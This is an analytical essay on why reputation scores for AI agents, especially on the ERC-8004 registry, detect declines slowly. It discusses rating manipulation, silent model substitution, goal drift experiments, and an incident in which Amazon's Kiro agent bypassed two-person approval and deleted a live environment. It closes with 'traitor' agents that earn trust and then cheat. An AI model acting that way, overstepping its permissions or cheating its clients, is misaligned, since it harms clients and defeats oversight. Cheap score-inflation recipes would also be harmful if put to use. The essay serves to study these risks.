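The recruiters in one experiment were closer to the position of a client who reads a score, because they knew how accurate their AI was supposed to be. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability, which earlier tests had measured. Each recruiter was randomly assigned an AI that was always right, one that was right about 85 per cent of the time, one that was right about 75 per cent of the time, or no AI. Recruiters with the 75 per cent AI spent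 more time on each application than those with the 85 per cent AI, followed its advice less often and judged more accurately. Both groups did better on average than recruiters without AI. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account, not for their yes-or-no decisions, so the experiment is evidence that a higher stated accuracy reduces effort, but weaker evidence that it makes the final decisions worse.

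None of these systems declined gradually. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* did vary the reliability of an automated aid from block to block, and gave participants immediate feedback on their own performance. Their trust depended on the aid's initial reliability and did not follow the later changes. A client's private opinion of an agent may therefore lag much as the agent's public score does.

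Evidence about current AI agents comes mostly from programmers. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) interprets the gradual rise as a sign of accumulating trust, but cautions that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the rise may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. They supervised it differently, but the figures don't show whether they caught fewer errors.

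*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without looking closely. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy did this more. The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, but the pattern matters for feedback because a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code the developer reviews. Trust is only one cause of lax approval. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also mentioned risk, task complexity and time pressure, and one admitted to approving requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

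*Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) presents a coding agent that learns from a developer's decisions and asks for less oversight on kinds of work where it has earned trust. It asks for more on unfamiliar work, which would help if the task changed, but a slow decline on familiar work would happen where the developer is looking least.

People do not necessarily check a system less as they come to trust it more. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) raises the possibility that people who use chatbots check answers out of routine, whether or not they trust the system, partly because a quick check takes little effort. Comparing an invoice with a purchase order and a bank record takes more effort, so people may not check invoices as routinely.

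Less checking can greatly delay the fall in an agent's score. Suppose that clients of the agent with 1,000 earlier tasks begin to check only half of its work when the decline starts. If they send no report on unchecked tasks, the score takes about 1,500 tasks to drop below 90 per cent instead of 833. If they report every unchecked task as a success because nothing seemed wrong, it takes about 9,000, since the agent then appears to fail only 11 per cent of the time. If they checked less than 45 per cent of its work and still reported the rest as successes, the apparent failure rate would stay below 10 per cent and the score would never drop below 90 per cent.

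### When a long record is good evidence

If an agent's success rate is stable, a long record should not count against its score, because a client learns more from 1,000 tasks than from 100. ElSalamouny and colleagues accept this, and say that discounting the past is clearly wrong in that case.

But the score doesn't show whether that condition holds. By the time the declining agent's score falls to 90 per cent, it has failed 183 of 1,833 tasks, the same total as an agent with a steady success rate of 90 per cent. The sequence of results would distinguish the two, because the steady agent would have failed about 100 of its first 1,000 tasks and 83 of the rest, while the declining agent failed 20 and then 163.

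A long run without a decline is some evidence that the agent is stable, but it is much stronger evidence about the agent's success rate. We can roughly estimate the risk by applying the beta method to the chance that a decline begins at any given task, again with equal starting weights. After 1,000 tasks without a decline, the probability of another 1,000 without one is 1,001/2,001, or about one half. Equal starting weights are probably too pessimistic for a carefully maintained agent. A client could make a better estimate by knowing how often operators replace the model or rewrite the instructions, but the score doesn't show this.

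## What the feedback leaves out

An average score falls late even when every failure leads to a bad report. Many failures never lead to one, so they don't lower the score at all.

### Correct results and broken rules

A client usually rates what it can see, which is the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measures how much this misses. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model handles customer service for an airline or an online shop, with a written policy to follow and a simulated customer. Broadly, a task counts as a success if the agent leaves the bookings or orders as they should be. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times with GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, then used GPT-5 to judge the full transcripts. It checked whether the agent obeyed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported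 data accurately, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes failed at least one of these checks, depending on the model and the type of task. Mistral, for instance, made up prices and confirmation numbers. A customer might notice an unanswered question but has little reason to doubt a false refund rule. Any violation, however minor, disqualified a success, so the figures don't measure only serious misconduct. The judge was fairly reliable. The researchers read all 131 successes it disqualified in the airline tasks and agreed with it at least about 94 per cent of the time.

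If the operator of a shop's agent had replaced Kimi with Mistral, the success rate on the shop tasks would have risen from 61 to 68 per cent, but the share of tasks completed without a violation would have fallen from 27 to 16 per cent. A score based on results would have gone up. Newer models may well break fewer rules, but a client who sees only results still couldn't tell whether they do.

### Faults that surface later

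If the invoice agent applies the wrong tax rate, the client may not find out until an accountant closes the books for the year, long after giving the agent a good rating.

ERC-8004 lets clients withdraw a report and post a new one. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found 980 reports and no withdrawals for the first 10,000 agents registered there. The data cover only about ten weeks, so clients may have discovered few faults after posting their reports, but there is no sign yet that they go back to correct their ratings.

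A delay in discovering failures can cause a longer delay in the fall of an agent's score. For the agent whose success rate fell from 98 to 78 per cent over 200 tasks, after 1,000 good ones, the score takes 833 tasks to drop below 90 per cent if clients report every failure at once. If each failure comes to light 500 tasks after it happens, and clients wait until then before rating, the score takes 1,333 tasks. If they instead rate every task a success straight away and correct the failures 500 tasks later, it takes about 1,750, because the latest 500 tasks always count as successes. Without those corrections, the score does not drop at all.

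### Changing work and changing raters

A score that merges different tasks can hide a decline when the mix of work changes. In Cao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 succeeded on 79 per cent of the shop tasks and 60 per cent of the airline tasks. An agent with those rates that did equal amounts of both would succeed 69.5 per cent of the time. If shop work then grew to nine tasks in ten and the agent got seven percentage points worse at both kinds, it would succeed on 70.1 per cent of new tasks. Its score would rise slightly even though both shop and airline clients were getting worse service. An agent that takes on harder work can also lose points without getting worse. Separate records for each kind of task, like AgentReputation's cards, would avoid both errors.

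Raters also differ in how strict they are. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024), a study of restaurant ratings, identifies groups of users who tend to give lower ratings than others. If an agent's strict clients leave and its generous ones stay, its average rises. Standards can shift over time as well. The same study cites research on oDesk, a freelancing platform, where average ratings rose by one star over seven years. In a test on an online labour market, *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) found that a client's ratings may inflate by a full point after the client has given 100 of them, although the average across all clients showed no visible rise in 90 days. If raters slowly become more generous, an agent's average could stay the same while its work gets worse.

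High ratings also make it hard to tell agents apart. *Reputation dependent pricing strategy* (2021) reports that the median eBay seller has 100 per cent positive feedback and that a seller at the tenth percentile has 98.21 per cent. A seller could therefore fall from the median to the tenth percentile and lose less than two percentage points. According to the paper, ratings are this high partly because buyers worry about retaliation if they criticise a seller in public. If so, some buyers who notice a seller getting worse choose not to report it.

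### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose clients notice every harmful action and report it honestly, and an agent has completed 1,000 tasks without a harmful action. If the chance of harm on each task is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. For any large number n of clean tasks, the upper limit is roughly 3/n. An agent would need about 30,000 clean tasks to support a claim that it does harm less than once in 10,000 tasks.

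A change in such a rate is just as hard to see. If the rate of harmful actions rises from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000, the chance that the next 1,000 tasks show none is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

For an agent that hasn't changed, the chance of a clean run is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. A clean run is therefore only about 2.5 times as likely from the unchanged agent as from the changed one. A client who initially gave the change a 50 per cent probability should still give it 29 per cent after 1,000 clean tasks. Exactly one harmful action in 1,000 tasks would instead raise the probability to about 80 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the agent has changed.

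Suppose an agent's rate of harmful actions rises from 1 in 10,000 tasks to 1 in 1,000. Clients would need about 3,000 tasks at the new rate to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one harmful action. If each harmful action costs $20,000, the expected loss per task has already risen from $2 to $20.

Sharing reports helps a lot. A client with 20 tasks has only a 2 per cent chance of seeing a harmful action at the new rate, but 150 such clients between them have the 3,000 tasks they need. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* makes this case for shared records in general, arguing that no single agent can establish reliable knowledge of the services it uses and that many independent observers must corroborate that knowledge. But if clients report on only one task in ten, the agent will complete about 30,000 tasks, with around 30 harmful actions, before the shared record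 has 3,000 reports. The observers also have to be independent, and many on ERC-8004 don't seem to be.

### The ERC-8004 record

Xiong and colleagues collected every entry in ERC-8004's identity and reputation registries on three blockchains, from launch until 13 May 2026. They also collected the linked files, the transaction fees, and payments that fit the pattern of x402, a protocol agents use to pay for online services. The data include more than 150,000 feedback reports.

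| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Average reports per rated agent | 2.0 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Median cost of manipulating a score | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removal of flagged reports | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

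Xiong and colleagues set four conditions for treating an average of these reports as a sign of trustworthiness, and they conclude that the registry meets none of them.

The first condition is commensurability, which means that the reports measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets clients label their values freely, and values with the same label can be on different scales. Among 19 Ethereum reports labelled "review", the median was 4 but a quarter were 86 or higher, so some clients were probably rating out of 5 and others out of 100. A service that accepts only values from 0 to 100 would treat a rating of four stars out of five as 4 out of 100. Among 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, there was no correlation between their scores on the two.

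A score must also be robust, so that a few hostile reports can't move it wherever they like. The registry's own summary function takes a plain mean and accepts enormous values. If an agent has n reports with a mean of m, a single report can move the mean to any target τ if its value is

(n + 1)τ − nm

The most-rated agent had 1,552 reports with a mean of 99.9, and one report of about −155,000 would bring it down to zero. Capping values at 100 stops this attack. An operator can still post several top ratings, and the number it needs to lift a score to τ is

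n(τ − m) / (100 − τ)

rounded up. For an agent with four reports that average 85, two perfect ratings are enough to reach 90. The median agent on each chain needed only one. The formula also points to an awkward trade-off, because the n that makes manipulation expensive is the same n that makes an average slow to show a decline.

The standard defends against such attacks by having the caller list trusted reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues observe that the systems for rating reviewers don't exist yet.

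The third condition, groundedness, is that every report reflects a real interaction, but the registry doesn't require proof of one. Between 98.7 and 100 per cent of reports, depending on the chain, had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8 per cent of reviewers had never made a payment of the type that x402 uses. Some may have used a free service or paid in another way, so missing evidence doesn't make a report false. A payment proof doesn't establish that a report is true, because the registry doesn't check the proofs. On Base, the Sybil analysis flagged 92.6 per cent of the reports with a payment proof, the same share as for reports with no evidence.

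The last condition, economic soundness, is that manipulating a score should cost more than the manipulator can gain. Posting a report costs only the transaction fee, and the median agent needs one extra report to reach a score of 90, so manipulating its score costs a single fee. Among agents on Base with at least one traceable payment, the median had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of manipulation. These sums are tiny, but the cost wouldn't rise if agents began to handle thousands of dollars.

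### Reviewers with a common funder

A new wallet normally needs a deposit before it can pay transaction fees. To find Sybil identities, Xiong and colleagues therefore traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on, and grouped the wallets that led back to the same source. The flagged shares in the table come from this method.

Wallets funded from the same source may be coordinated, but one company could also fund wallets for many unrelated customers, so the researchers call the groups "candidate" campaigns. For some groups, an innocent explanation is hard to believe. On Base, a single operator funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets made no further transactions. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with one funder wrote 21,863 reports, about three quarters of all the feedback on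 that chain.

False reports can raise or lower an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reports, the flagged ones raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base have no unflagged reports, so this comparison can't be made for them.

The registries have grown since May, though counts of their size vary widely. Xiong and colleagues found 173,473 registered agents on the three chains they studied. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin and Chen, 2026) analysed 386,665 identities, and *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) put the number above 550,000 by October. Aspern, a data service that publishes its own figures, showed 2.36 million around the end of November 2026. The counts may differ partly because they cover different chains.

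Reports matter more than registrations, and Aspern's self-published counts of them are discouraging. Ten addresses wrote 34 per cent of the 911,582 ratings Aspern had read, and 92 per cent of rated agents had exactly one rater. Feedback was concentrated from the start, with one address writing 645 of the 980 reports in Liu's data. Liu cautions that concentration alone doesn't establish malice. An honest monitoring service that tests many agents would produce the same pattern, though its reports would still come from one observer using one set of tests.

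### Drift with few or false reports

If a declining agent and a stable one receive the same reports, every scoring rule gives them the same score. This happens often when each agent has only a few reports. Rated agents on Base average about four. If an agent's success rate fell from 98 to 78 per cent and four clients then reported honestly, all four reports would be positive 37 per cent of the time (0.78⁴). With two reports, the average on Ethereum, both would be positive 61 per cent of the time. To show that the agent had changed, clients would also need reports from before the fall.

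False reports can hide a decline even when honest ones are plentiful. Suppose 93 of every 100 reports are false and positive, close to the flagged share on Base. If the agent's true success rate falls from 98 to 78 per cent, its average score falls only from 99.9 to 98.5. A rule that could recognise the false reports would show the decline much more clearly, but it would have only seven honest reports in every hundred to use. Removing the flagged reports would leave most rated agents on Base with none.

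Giving recent reports more weight doesn't solve this, since an operator can keep buying new ones. If an agent fails 22 tasks in 100, its operator needs 1.2 fake positive reports for each honest report to hold the score at 90 per cent. At the median fee on Base, that costs about a third of a cent per task.

Xiong and colleagues recommend that the standard require each report to refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment, and limit the influence of reviewers who share a funder. Both changes would make false reports more expensive. An operator could still pay its own agent from wallets it controls and get most of the money back, so the payment requirement would work much better if combined with the limit on shared funders. Neither change would help when an honest client pays for the work but misses the fault.

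## How an AI agent changes while its identity stays the same

Honest reports linked to real payments may still describe software that an agent no longer runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, divides an agent into a model, which does the planning; a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and returns the results; and a scaffold, which supplies tools and memory. An operator can replace any of these parts while the agent keeps its ERC-8004 number and all its feedback. The agent's behaviour can also change when no part is replaced.

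| What changes | Usual pace | Who can see it directly | Does anyone intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's model | Abrupt, unless the provider phases it in | The provider | Usually, but not the side effects |
| Prompt, tools or permissions | Abrupt at each edit, though small edits add up | The operator | Usually, but not the side effects |
| Memory and context | Gradual | The operator, by reading the logs | Rarely |
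| Influence from other agents | Gradual, or abrupt when one agent takes over from another | Each operator, for its own agent only | Only if someone is manipulating the agent |
| The work itself | Either | The clients who send it | Not as a change to the agent |

### Model updates

An operator that rents a model sends requests to an endpoint, an address where a provider runs the model. The provider can change what runs there without notice.

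Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84 to 51 per cent, partly because the newer version was less likely to follow prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task. The models are now old, but the result shows that a single round of updates can make one agent worse and another better at the same task. Because the study compared versions three months apart, it can't show whether the changes happened gradually or all at once.

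Hourly measurements give a better idea of when changes happen. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) covered 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months. The researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the most likely first tokens (pieces of text) of its reply. To compare two periods, they measured how far the average probabilities had moved, then shuffled the readings many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap that large. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15 per cent of the total. The rate varied widely between providers. Fireworks had 2.2 changes per endpoint per year, while Chutes had 0.8.

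This is good evidence that models change while their names stay the same, but weaker evidence that agents get worse. The test can detect a single step of extra training, but it also reacts to new hardware. It works only on endpoints that return probabilities, which were 23 per cent of those the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers.

Some changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that degraded its models' answers in 2025. The faults went unnoticed for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the invoice agent's success rate fell from 98 to 78 per cent on 16 per cent of its requests, its overall rate would be 94.8 per cent. A client would see about five errors in 100 invoices instead of two, and could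 easily mistake the difference for chance.

An update can also change how an agent works without making its answers look worse. Mirza's *Agentic drift*, an IBM article that promotes the company's testing tools, describes a hypothetical agent that plans fibre-optic routes. After a model update, the agent stops checking that a customer's two cables follow separate paths, because skipping the check is faster. Clients might well rate the quicker service more highly until a single accident cut both cables.

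### Cheaper models under the advertised name

A provider can also advertise one model and run another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) counts a model as substituted, whether by mistake or fraud, when answers from the provider's endpoint to a given prompt follow a different probability distribution from the advertised model's. For example, the provider might run a version with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

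In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They identified 17 such services, which researchers had used in 187 academic papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Their main test compared the endpoints' replies to specially chosen prompts with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed this identity check, and three more gave replies that differed substantially from the official model's. On MedQA, a medical benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through the official service and about 37 per cent through the three resellers.

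These are large differences, but they don't show how common substitution is among ordinary providers. Zhang and colleagues also caution that a matching fingerprint is probabilistic evidence and doesn't establish that a reseller meant to deceive. They couldn't tell whether the services changed models over time, which matters for reputation. If an agent has always run on the weaker model, its record already reflects that model's work. The record becomes misleading when the switch happens after the agent has earned its score.

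A provider could make the switch gradually, sending 5 per cent of requests to a cheaper model, then 10 per cent, and so on. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for this partial substitution. A single reply cannot reveal it, so the auditor collects a batch of replies from the endpoint. The auditor then runs a copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it. Settings differ even between honest providers, and this tends to make a whole batch more or less surprising. The test therefore corrects for any shift across the batch, then counts the replies that still look highly unusual.

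With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged at most 6.9 per cent of audits on any of 26 ordinary endpoints that the researchers treated as honest. They simulated dishonest endpoints by mixing in replies from other models. In the four main settings, the test caught a 10 per cent substitution in 33, 69, 89 and 100 per cent of audits, and a 5 per cent substitution in 9, 19, 29 and 95 per cent. When the substitute was an earlier release of the same model, the test in one setting missed a 10 per cent substitution entirely and caught a 25 per cent substitution in only 7 per cent of audits. A careful provider could therefore avoid reliable detection for some time. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it cannot check models that developers keep private.

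*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that users and outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface and have to check a model after the fact. An agent's client has even less access and often can't send test prompts to the model at all. The operator may not know that the model has changed either, and may in good faith advertise one that its agent no longer uses.

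### Edits by the operator

An operator knows when it edits its agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each request, but it may not know what the edit will do. Someone may also edit the prompt without the operator's approval. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, xAI's chatbot, ran with altered system prompts for users on the social network X. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

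An agent's permissions can matter more than the wording of its instructions. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was given a bug to fix and inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the rule that two people must approve a change to a live system. It decided to delete and rebuild the environment, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Because broader permissions can let an equally competent agent do more damage, a good record earned with narrow permissions is poor evidence of how safely an agent will use broad ones.

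### Goal drift in long sessions

A language model produces each reply from its context, which is the text it receives as input. An agent's context includes the system prompt, earlier messages and the results of its actions. The context grows during a session, and the agent may move away from its instructions even though the model and system prompt stay the same. Researchers call this goal drift.

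Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. The agent managed a portfolio with a goal in its system prompt, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Emails and news articles pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ever ordering it to switch. The main score was

drift = share of budget invested in line with the goal without pressure − the same share under pressure

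so an agent that went from 80 to 60 per cent scored 0.2. Negative values counted as zero, and the researchers averaged over 20 runs.

With an ordinary prompt, four models from Anthropic and OpenAI had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was emissions. Adding a few sentences telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal reduced drift significantly for every model.

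In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps under the profit goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made a purchase that counted as drift, though it sometimes failed to sell old holdings. The agents generally drifted more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions, which would make the drift harder for a client to notice.

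Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by altering the context. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. The drift seemed to come more from agents copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour than from distance from the original instructions. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive.

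Newer models drifted less. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with several 2025 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But resistance in one simulation may not carry over to others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a rule in the system prompt and 12 programming tasks in random order, with comments in the code that argued against the rule. In one setting, the rule told agents to save time by relying on a stored login check, while the comments urged them to check again for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule more often as the session continued, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely broke it.

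GPT-5 mini and Haiku drifted mainly towards security and privacy, so some clients might have welcomed the disobedience. In another setting, Grok Code Fast 1 drifted the other way and exported users' records without anonymising them. A satisfaction rating might miss either change. In their survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) include goal drift among the quantities that developers can report directly rather than infer from task success.

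All three experiments applied stronger and more persistent pressure than most agents are likely to face, and each run was a single session. If the invoice agent starts every invoice with an empty context, this kind of drift won't carry over to the next invoice. An agent that keeps notes between jobs could carry the drift forward, but these experiments didn't test that.

### Drift in reported incidents

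There is some evidence of drift outside simulations. Wang and colleagues collected failures from two public databases of AI incidents, which held 3,754 records on 17 June 2026. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for records labelled "agentic", and for titles containing "agent" or "bot". Removing duplicates and cases that didn't involve a real failure between an agent and people left 695 incidents.

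Two researchers read the source reports and assigned each incident to one or more of 12 types of failure. They classed 56 incidents, or 8 per cent, as accumulated behavioural drift, in which the agent had moved away from its intended role or from what its user currently wanted over repeated interactions. In 43 of these, a person took part in every step, and in the other 13 the agent worked more independently. One of those 13 involved a Claude agent that ran an office vending business for three weeks. Customers gradually talked it into offering discounts, giving away goods and setting prices to zero, until the business went broke.

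An agent can also change quickly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which adapted to what people said to it, began producing racist abuse within 16 hours of its release in 2016.

Wang and colleagues stress that their counts describe reported incidents and don't measure how often each failure occurs. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had left out and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests the search missed about 230 in total. The databases probably miss gradual declines too, because news outlets are unlikely to report on an agent that slowly gets worse at reading invoices.

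### Influence from other agents

Agents that work together add to one another's context. Menon and colleagues tested stronger models taking over from a weaker one by giving newer models the record of a 30-step session in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, and having them continue it for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had held to the goal when working alone, but they continued GPT-4o mini's drift and usually made it worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. After a longer session with a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did.

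Good behaviour may also carry over from one model to another. In experiments by Arike and colleagues, GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a session that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had begun, although most differences between individual conditions were not statistically significant.

If the invoice agent starts taking over half-finished jobs from a cheaper agent, its success rate could fall, and clients would blame it because its name is on the answer. The invoice agent's operator could find the cause by reading the handover, but might not have access to the other agent's instructions. These experiments passed on a session only once, so they don't show how fast two agents would change if they influenced each other for months.

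### New work for an unchanged agent

Harder or unfamiliar work can lower an agent's success rate even when the agent stays the same. The decline can be abrupt, as when a government introduces a new tax rate on 1 January, or gradual, as when suppliers adopt a new invoice format one by one. In either case, any test for changes to the model or prompt would correctly find none.

Menon and colleagues found that drift can depend heavily on the task. They repeated the handover test in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to treat the sickest first. This time, nearly all the models returned to their assigned goal, and only Qwen3-235B kept drifting noticeably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue was simpler than managing a portfolio. Behaviour also depends on the rule an agent is given. GPT-5 mini, which abandoned the rule about login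 checks, almost never broke a rule to protect privacy. A client who moved the model from one kind of work to the other would get very different behaviour from the same software.

### Whether an agent is stable enough to score

An agent can change in so many ways that its past may not predict its future behaviour. *Why Not Reputation?* takes this view in the documentation for Bound, a project that prefers to limit what a client can lose. It argues that reputation assumes stable preferences and decision-making, which agents built on language models lack because their answers are partly random, a provider can change the model silently, and unfamiliar situations can produce unpredictable behaviour. It concludes that anyone who scores such an agent is "scoring a distribution, not an entity", but presents no data for this.

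A reputation score can be useful even if no record can predict every answer an agent gives. Let c be the agent's configuration, which includes its model, prompt, tools and memory, and let D be the mix of tasks it receives. The agent has some probability p(c, D) of succeeding at a task drawn from D. While c and D stay fixed, the share of tasks at which it has succeeded is a good estimate of p. With p = 0.98 and 1,000 independent tasks, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.44 percentage points.

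There is evidence that unchanged models have steady output distributions. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks, the probabilities it returned varied between requests but stayed around the same average. Substitution tests such as *API-TAIL* also depend on each model having a recognisable pattern of replies. If two versions of an agent had the same distribution of outputs for every input, and their tools responded identically, they would have equal success rates on the same work. The evidence is less complete for long tasks, because it comes mostly from short replies and small differences can build up over many steps.

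Bound is right that a silent update can invalidate a record. A client who relied on GPT-4's March results for prime numbers would have been badly misled in June. But Bound goes too far in calling the old record "irrelevant" from the moment of an update, because many updates are small and leave most behaviour intact. How useful the old record remains depends on how similar the two versions are, which clients usually can't judge. A client who knew the date of the update could count only later reports, but the estimate would be less certain: with 50 reports instead of 1,000, the standard error rises from 0.44 to about 2 percentage points.

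The point about unfamiliar situations is also correct, because p(c, D) describes only the work in D. The same point applies to human contractors, and it is a reason not to rely on a record for new kinds of work.

Agents with lasting memory are the hardest case for defending reputation scores, because their configuration changes a little after every job. But the change can follow a pattern. GPT-5 mini's rule-breaking rose with the number of tasks across ten runs, so a client could estimate its behaviour on the first and ninth tasks separately instead of using a single average that describes neither. Other changes are less regular. Menon and colleagues saw large differences between runs of the same model after a handover, and a client would need many more observations to predict those.

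Past behaviour can predict an agent's future behaviour as long as its configuration and work stay much the same. But ERC-8004's standard feedback format has no dedicated field for a model version, so a client who reads 1,000 reports can't tell how many configurations they describe.

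## Agents that build a good record in order to exploit it

An operator can also plan for its agent to earn a good record honestly and then use the resulting trust to cheat. Hoffman and colleagues call such an agent a traitor. The method doesn't require false feedback or a change of identity.

*Smart cheaters do prosper* (2008), the University of Waterloo's notice of a talk by the computer scientist Reid Kerr, criticizes designers for often testing reputation systems only against simple agents that cheat at random. An agent that plans can choose when to cheat and whom. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) attacked several marketplace reputation systems using only sequences of honest and dishonest sales, and found that cheating could still be profitable.

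### Spending a good record

Suppose clients accept any agent whose plain average is at least 90 per cent. An agent with 1,000 successes and no failures can fail the next 111 times and still be accepted, because 1,000/1,111 is just above 90 per cent. In general, n straight successes allow up to n(1 − T)/T failures before the average falls below a threshold of T.

A burst of 111 failures would alarm anyone who read the individual reports. If the agent instead fails one task in five, its score takes 1,000 tasks to drop to 90 per cent. That allows it 200 failures, because the successes in between raise its score. Once it reaches the threshold, it can keep failing one task in ten indefinitely without dropping below it. It can also run an on-off attack, using periods of honest work to build a new surplus.

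### Choosing the transaction and the moment

An agent can profit more by choosing which transactions to cheat on. Suppose the invoice agent handles 999 invoices of $50 correctly and diverts the payment on one of $50,000. It has a 99.9 per cent success rate but has stolen slightly more than the total value of the invoices it handled honestly. Kerr and Cohen's work made this a standard item on the list of attacks, called value imbalance. *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, by Salehi-Abari and White, describes a con-man that works the same way. It cooperates until a high-risk interaction comes along and then cheats. Afterwards it can either drop the victim or win back the lost trust.

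The beta reputation system allows ratings to be weighted by value. With that weighting, the agent's score after the theft would be about 50 per cent, which is a clear warning to the next client. But the score would have been 100 per cent just before the theft, so the weighting would not have protected the victim. A separate record for large invoices would have helped more, because it would have shown that the agent had not handled any before.

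The agent can also exploit the delay before feedback arrives, which is called a reputation lag attack. If faults come to light 500 invoices after they happen, an agent can cheat on 500 invoices before the first bad report appears. Software makes this worse, since one agent can serve hundreds of clients at once and finish with all of them before the first one notices. *The Reputation Lag Attack* (Sirur and Muller, 2019) models the attack formally and proves that, where scores do not decay, the most damaging attacker cooperates first, waits for good reports to spread, and then cheats. It also proves that more communication between users always helps them. Working out how to fit in a given number of bad interactions is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly, but an attacker doesn't need the best possible plan to carry out the attack.

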